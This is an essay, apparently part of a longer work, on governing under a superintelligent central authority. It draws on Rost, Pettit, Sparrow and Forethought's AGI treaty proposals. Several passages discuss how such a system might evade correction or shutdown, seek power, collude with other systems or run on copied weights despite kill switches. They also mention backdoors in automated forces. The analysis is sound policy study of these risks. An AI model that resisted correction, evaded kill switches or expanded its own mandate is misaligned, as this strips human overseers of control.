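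Values are harder to change than languages. In 2000, Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared surveys from 65 societies and found that economic growth moved values in broadly similar directions, but countries with different religious histories stayed far apart. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that the values of 76 countries had diverged since 1981, especially on tolerance, although neighboring countries had often grown more alike.

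A common authority may bring cultures closer together than trade alone does. Plamen Akaliyski found in 2019 that the longer a country had been in the EU, the closer its values were to those of the founding members. He also found that new members had converged on old ones since the early 1990s, while countries outside the integration process had drifted away. This doesn't prove that membership caused the convergence, since countries moving toward the founders' values may also have been keener to join, and EU law imposes some of the similarity directly.

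Open markets can increase variety within a place while making places more alike. In 1987 the European Court of Justice made Germany admit foreign beers that broke its purity rules. German drinkers gained more choice, and German brewers largely kept their old recipes. Small cultures can find it harder to compete in open markets. Canada taxed advertising in Canadian editions of magazines with mostly American content, until the World Trade Organization ruled against the tax in 1997.

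A community that wants to stay distinctive may therefore need barriers, but a central authority that protects a common market will tend to remove them. Alexander's UniGov would instead help each island keep out media it disliked. That would preserve more difference between the islands, but it would also help their leaders hide the alternatives from members who might want to leave. UniGov's class would have to make up for whatever the island blocked.

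## What changes when no unit can resist the center

Every center so far has needed something from the people below it. The early American Congress needed the states' money, Beijing needed provincial officials, the EU needs national judges, and the Security Council has to borrow its troops. When a center broke its promises, units could therefore punish it by withholding what it needed. A superintelligent center, one that either is or commands AI far more capable than any human institution, might need nothing from them. Many historical federal safeguards would then stop working, even if they remained in the constitution.

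### What a center would stop needing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers the tax revenue, security forces and working legal system that states get from their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from what they produced. A government would then have less reason to educate people or to leave them free to innovate.

Soldiers can refuse orders, as the Massachusetts militia did in 1786, but machines would refuse only if their designers had made them able to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated forces could make coups more likely, because someone could seize control of them through a backdoor, an insider's hidden instructions or a cyberattack. A center with enough AI could also replace the local officials who carry out its laws, and might infer much of what they now report.

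*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares such a government to states that live off oil and so need little work from their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent oil money on free health care and public jobs for their citizens. Those citizens still have very little power over their rulers. A center that no longer needs its people may also treat them well, but that will depend on what it wants.

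In the model of exit costs, the units could make the center return most of what it collected because it wanted their future payments. If the center no longer values those payments, threatening to withhold them won't deter it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose federal-style checks among the people, the state, companies and AI systems in *The Digital Gorilla*. They acknowledge that such checks presuppose "a governance structure capable of distributing power". That structure may not exist if one party can do without all the others.

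If a group of people commands the AI, they still need each other's cooperation and can split, but an AI that rules by itself would not have even that weakness.

### Rost's test of a limited superintelligence

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence could hold a limited office above ordinary governments. The paper, from April 2026, defines "bounded superintelligent authority" by five conditions:

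- An AI system far more capable than any human institution, across most of the work of government, has a defined role.
- A constitution limits it to a specified domain, such as checking that states comply with treaties.
- Lower governments keep full authority over everything they have not delegated.
- Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
- They must also reauthorize it periodically.

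Formally, this system is not a singleton because people can dissolve it, but Rost doubts that they could in practice. He assumes the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the problems he finds would arise even if its builders had given it broadly good aims.

He tests the arrangement on six dimensions and treats each as a necessary condition.

| Dimension | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
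| Legitimacy | Can people judge the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose sanctions? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power over them? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
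| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where it has to, within limits that hold? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the wider order survive if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would persist no matter how people built the system. He argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental ability.

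Rost's example for legitimacy is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult it, with warnings, although its developer chose to keep the method secret. A superintelligence might be willing to explain all of its reasoning, but no human mind could follow it. Rost accepts that if better tools could make that reasoning clear, the problem would be technical.

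The problem may be smaller than he suggests, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If a center located a hidden weapons laboratory through reasoning nobody understands, inspectors could still go and look. But they would have no similar way to check its claim that banning a certain technology had prevented a war.

The safeguards also stop being independent of each other. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one next time. These safeguards all depend on whether legislators can tell if the bank is doing its job. If overseers cannot judge a superintelligence's work, they can't assess its explanations, question it usefully or know when to replace it, so the three safeguards together would protect people little better than one.

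### How a limited mandate would grow

Rost describes three ways in which the center's mandate could grow. Legislatures might see how well the center performed and lawfully hand it one more subject at a time. The center might exceed its mandate in a pandemic or a financial collapse, succeed, and receive approval afterward. Or it might correctly point out that its own subject depends on others, since the boundaries between subjects are vague. He suggests a different remedy for each: a constitution that is hard to change, rules for crises agreed in advance, and an independent judge of the boundary.

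Subsidiarity would do little to limit the center. If a higher level may act only where lower levels cannot do the job, Rost thinks a center that does every job far better can meet that condition almost anywhere. Under Pius XI's stricter wording, a town could keep any hospital that was adequate, but people's standard of adequacy would probably rise. Suppose one in a hundred patients with some illness dies at the town's hospital, and only one in ten thousand would die under the center's care. Few residents would still call their hospital adequate, and many would ask the center to take over. A procedure like the EU's yellow cards would not help if the parliaments themselves wanted the transfer.

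A community could still refuse because it valued running its own affairs. That is a respectable reason, but it gets harder to act on as avoidable deaths increase.

### Whether the framework assumes its result

Rost took his six dimensions largely from democratic and republican theory, under which citizens should understand and contest what their rulers do. He applied them to a ruler that is by definition beyond its citizens' understanding. He answers the charge of circularity by arguing that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. He also argues that each failure can be read as a fault in the theory as well as in the proposal, which is why he calls for new theory.

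The second answer is better. Varied results for human institutions don't show that any superintelligence could pass. Rost also defines a gap in ability as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so a radical gap is bound to weaken accountability. The paper is therefore most useful as an account of what would fail together once a system reached that point. We can't use it to predict whether a particular system would reach it, or how soon.

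### Kind masters

Suppose the center never abuses its power. It leaves every province's schools, markets and customs alone, and everyone expects this to continue. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, would say that the provinces are still not free.

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) defines freedom as non-domination, the absence of anyone with the power to interfere in your choices at will. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit also imagines a person facing a row of open doors and a doorkeeper who is in charge, even if every door stays open, because he can shut any of them.

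The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony whose imperial rulers mostly ignore it. If the colony wins independence and its new government passes more laws than the empire did, people who equate freedom with being left alone must say the colony is now less free. Republicans say it is freer, because no outsider can overrule it at will anymore. A province under a tolerant singleton is in much the same position as the colony before independence.

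Pettit thinks a state does not dominate its people if citizens share control over its decisions equally, so that those who lose a vote can blame bad luck rather than a hostile will. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence could not meet this standard even if it consulted everyone, because citizens' final check on a government is their power to overthrow it, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence. In his view, people would be its pets and would have good reason to spend their time pleasing it.

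It may matter whether the center is a person or a machine. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, discusses a rival view from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the main evil is being ranked beneath another human being. On that view, a dictator who commanded a machine could subject people to this evil, but the machine itself could not. Kolodny still allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable. Pettit holds that any kind of agent can dominate people.

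### The case for judging by outcomes

Other philosophers reply that freedom from domination just amounts to security. If a province can be sure that nobody will interfere with it, they see little added value in nobody being able to. In *Debate*, Richard Arneson makes the related argument that democracy is legitimate only because it produces better consequences than the alternatives. By that standard, a center that reliably governed better would have the stronger claim to rule.

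Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope that God does not exist. He compares two futures in which humanity grows decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. In the first, humanity's AI can never act against human wishes, while in the second it steps in. The second future is clearly better, so Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible without ruling out justified interference. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

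His example shows that someone should be able to stop a massacre. It gives weaker support to a center that might overrule a province on matters that harm nobody outside that province. Pettit's theory also allows interference, provided the people subject to it share control over it.

The outcomes view depends heavily on the word "secure". Units that can resist the center get some of their security from that ability, but without it their security depends entirely on the center's motives. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore still has to ask how anyone would know what those motives are. Until somebody could answer that, the outcomes view and Pettit's would lead to the same practical advice. After that they would disagree, because Pettit would still object to a master who was certain to be kind.

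### Restraint in the center's own goals

Bostrom thought that a singleton need not share a bureaucracy's urge to expand. This suggests building restraint into the center's goals. A center with no wish to confiscate property would not need a province or a court to stop it, which would solve Weingast's problem that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Such restraint would protect weak units as well as strong ones, and it might outlast any human ruler's promise, since there would be no successor with different aims.

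The center's goals would have to be right. If it were told to leave the units alone except to prevent mass killing, that exception would be as hard to limit as any other power defined by its purpose. Lack of ambition wouldn't be enough either. Two of Rost's three routes don't require an ambitious center, since legislatures may offer it new policy areas and it may be asked to step in during crises. The center would have to turn down some requests from people it could help, and its designers would have to specify which.

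The center's goals would also have to be stable. Training can leave a system with aims its designers did not intend, and almost any aim gives a capable agent some reason to gain power and avoid interruption. A center that sincerely wanted to protect provincial self-government might suppress a political movement that threatened it. Fixing the goals permanently would prevent drift, but Sparrow notes that it would also lock in any mistake about people's interests.

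The alternative is to make the center corrigible, so that it accepts correction and shutdown. Rost sees three obvious ways to do this. The center might truly value accepting correction, but that requires people to have succeeded in shaping its goals, and they wanted correction as insurance in case they failed. Its architecture might make evasion impossible, but nobody has shown how to do that for a system this capable. Or it might be too weak to evade control, which contradicts the premise. He adds that the center might choose to accept correction because people's trust helps it govern. That reason weakens as the center needs people's cooperation less.

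Finally, outsiders would have to be able to verify the goals. A system that intends to keep its promises and one that is waiting until nobody can stop it may behave identically for years, so a good record is weak evidence. Inspectors would need to examine the goals directly, with tools that the center had not designed or influenced. They would also have to finish while the units could still refuse to hand over power, because they could not fix a flaw they discovered afterward.

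### A top body made up of the units

The units could run the center themselves. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such an arrangement in detail, although its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Nine founding countries would set up a project to build AGI, with the United States holding 52 percent of the shares and the other eight holding 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that kept the rules. The rest would be for sale, including to companies, but companies could not vote.

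Most questions would need only a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold by itself. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. But under the draft treaty, enforcing its rules is also a major decision. The United States could veto enforcement against itself, because no motion could reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

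Different voting weights could fix that. Any such body would still depend on the AI obeying the board rather than whoever controls its computers, and on the members not uniting against one of their own. It would also protect governments more directly than the people or minorities they govern, and most of the world's countries would have only a small share of the votes.

### Several systems that must agree

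Rost analyzes a single system but thinks that several systems with different objectives, able to check each other, could reduce the danger of domination and of one catastrophic failure. Suppose three systems must all approve any action against a province, and each would wrongly approve one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, only one harmful action in a thousand will get through. If the same company trained all three on the same data, they may make the same mistakes, and close to one in ten could get through.

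This arrangement assumes that the systems fail differently, that none can act alone, and that they don't collude against the units. The mutual restraint Deudney describes worked in the early United States because the states themselves did the restraining. Here the units would have no part in it, and would benefit from the rivalry between systems only if at least one system had a lasting reason to side with them.

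### Resources the center cannot run without

The units could also make the center depend on them again by design. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and the founders could decrypt them only if two-thirds agreed. The founders include countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips.

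Like Madison's state militias, these would be physical means of resistance. But a system needs its weights to run, so someone might copy them while they were in use. A center that could automate nearly the whole economy could probably also learn to make its own chips. Until then, a kill switch works only if the members notice a breach in time and can bear to use it. If their hospitals, power grids and food supplies all ran on the system, switching it off could hurt them more than the breach did. To keep the switch usable, they would have to maintain alternatives for years, at some expense, while the center offered to run all these services better.

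### An interim charter

Forethought also proposes that whoever governs the first AGI project should do so only for a limited time. It argues that nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help. The draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) takes as its model the international organization founded to establish and own the global satellite communications system. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States a majority of the votes. Permanent agreements replaced them in 1973 and capped any member's share at 40 percent. The United States gave up formal control on schedule, but it needed its partners, because a satellite link across an ocean is useless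 without a ground station at the other end. An AGI project might not need partners by the time its charter came up for renewal.

The charter therefore assumes that whoever holds power at the deadline will still be willing to negotiate, or that others can still force them to. Rome's time limit on dictators failed when neither condition held. Five years could also be far too long if an intelligence explosion took months.

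The draft has no fallback if members miss the deadline, so the interim rulers could carry on. The members could reverse that default by having the decryption keys expire unless two-thirds of the founders renewed them. The project would then need their agreement to keep running, unless it had already made a copy that worked without the keys.
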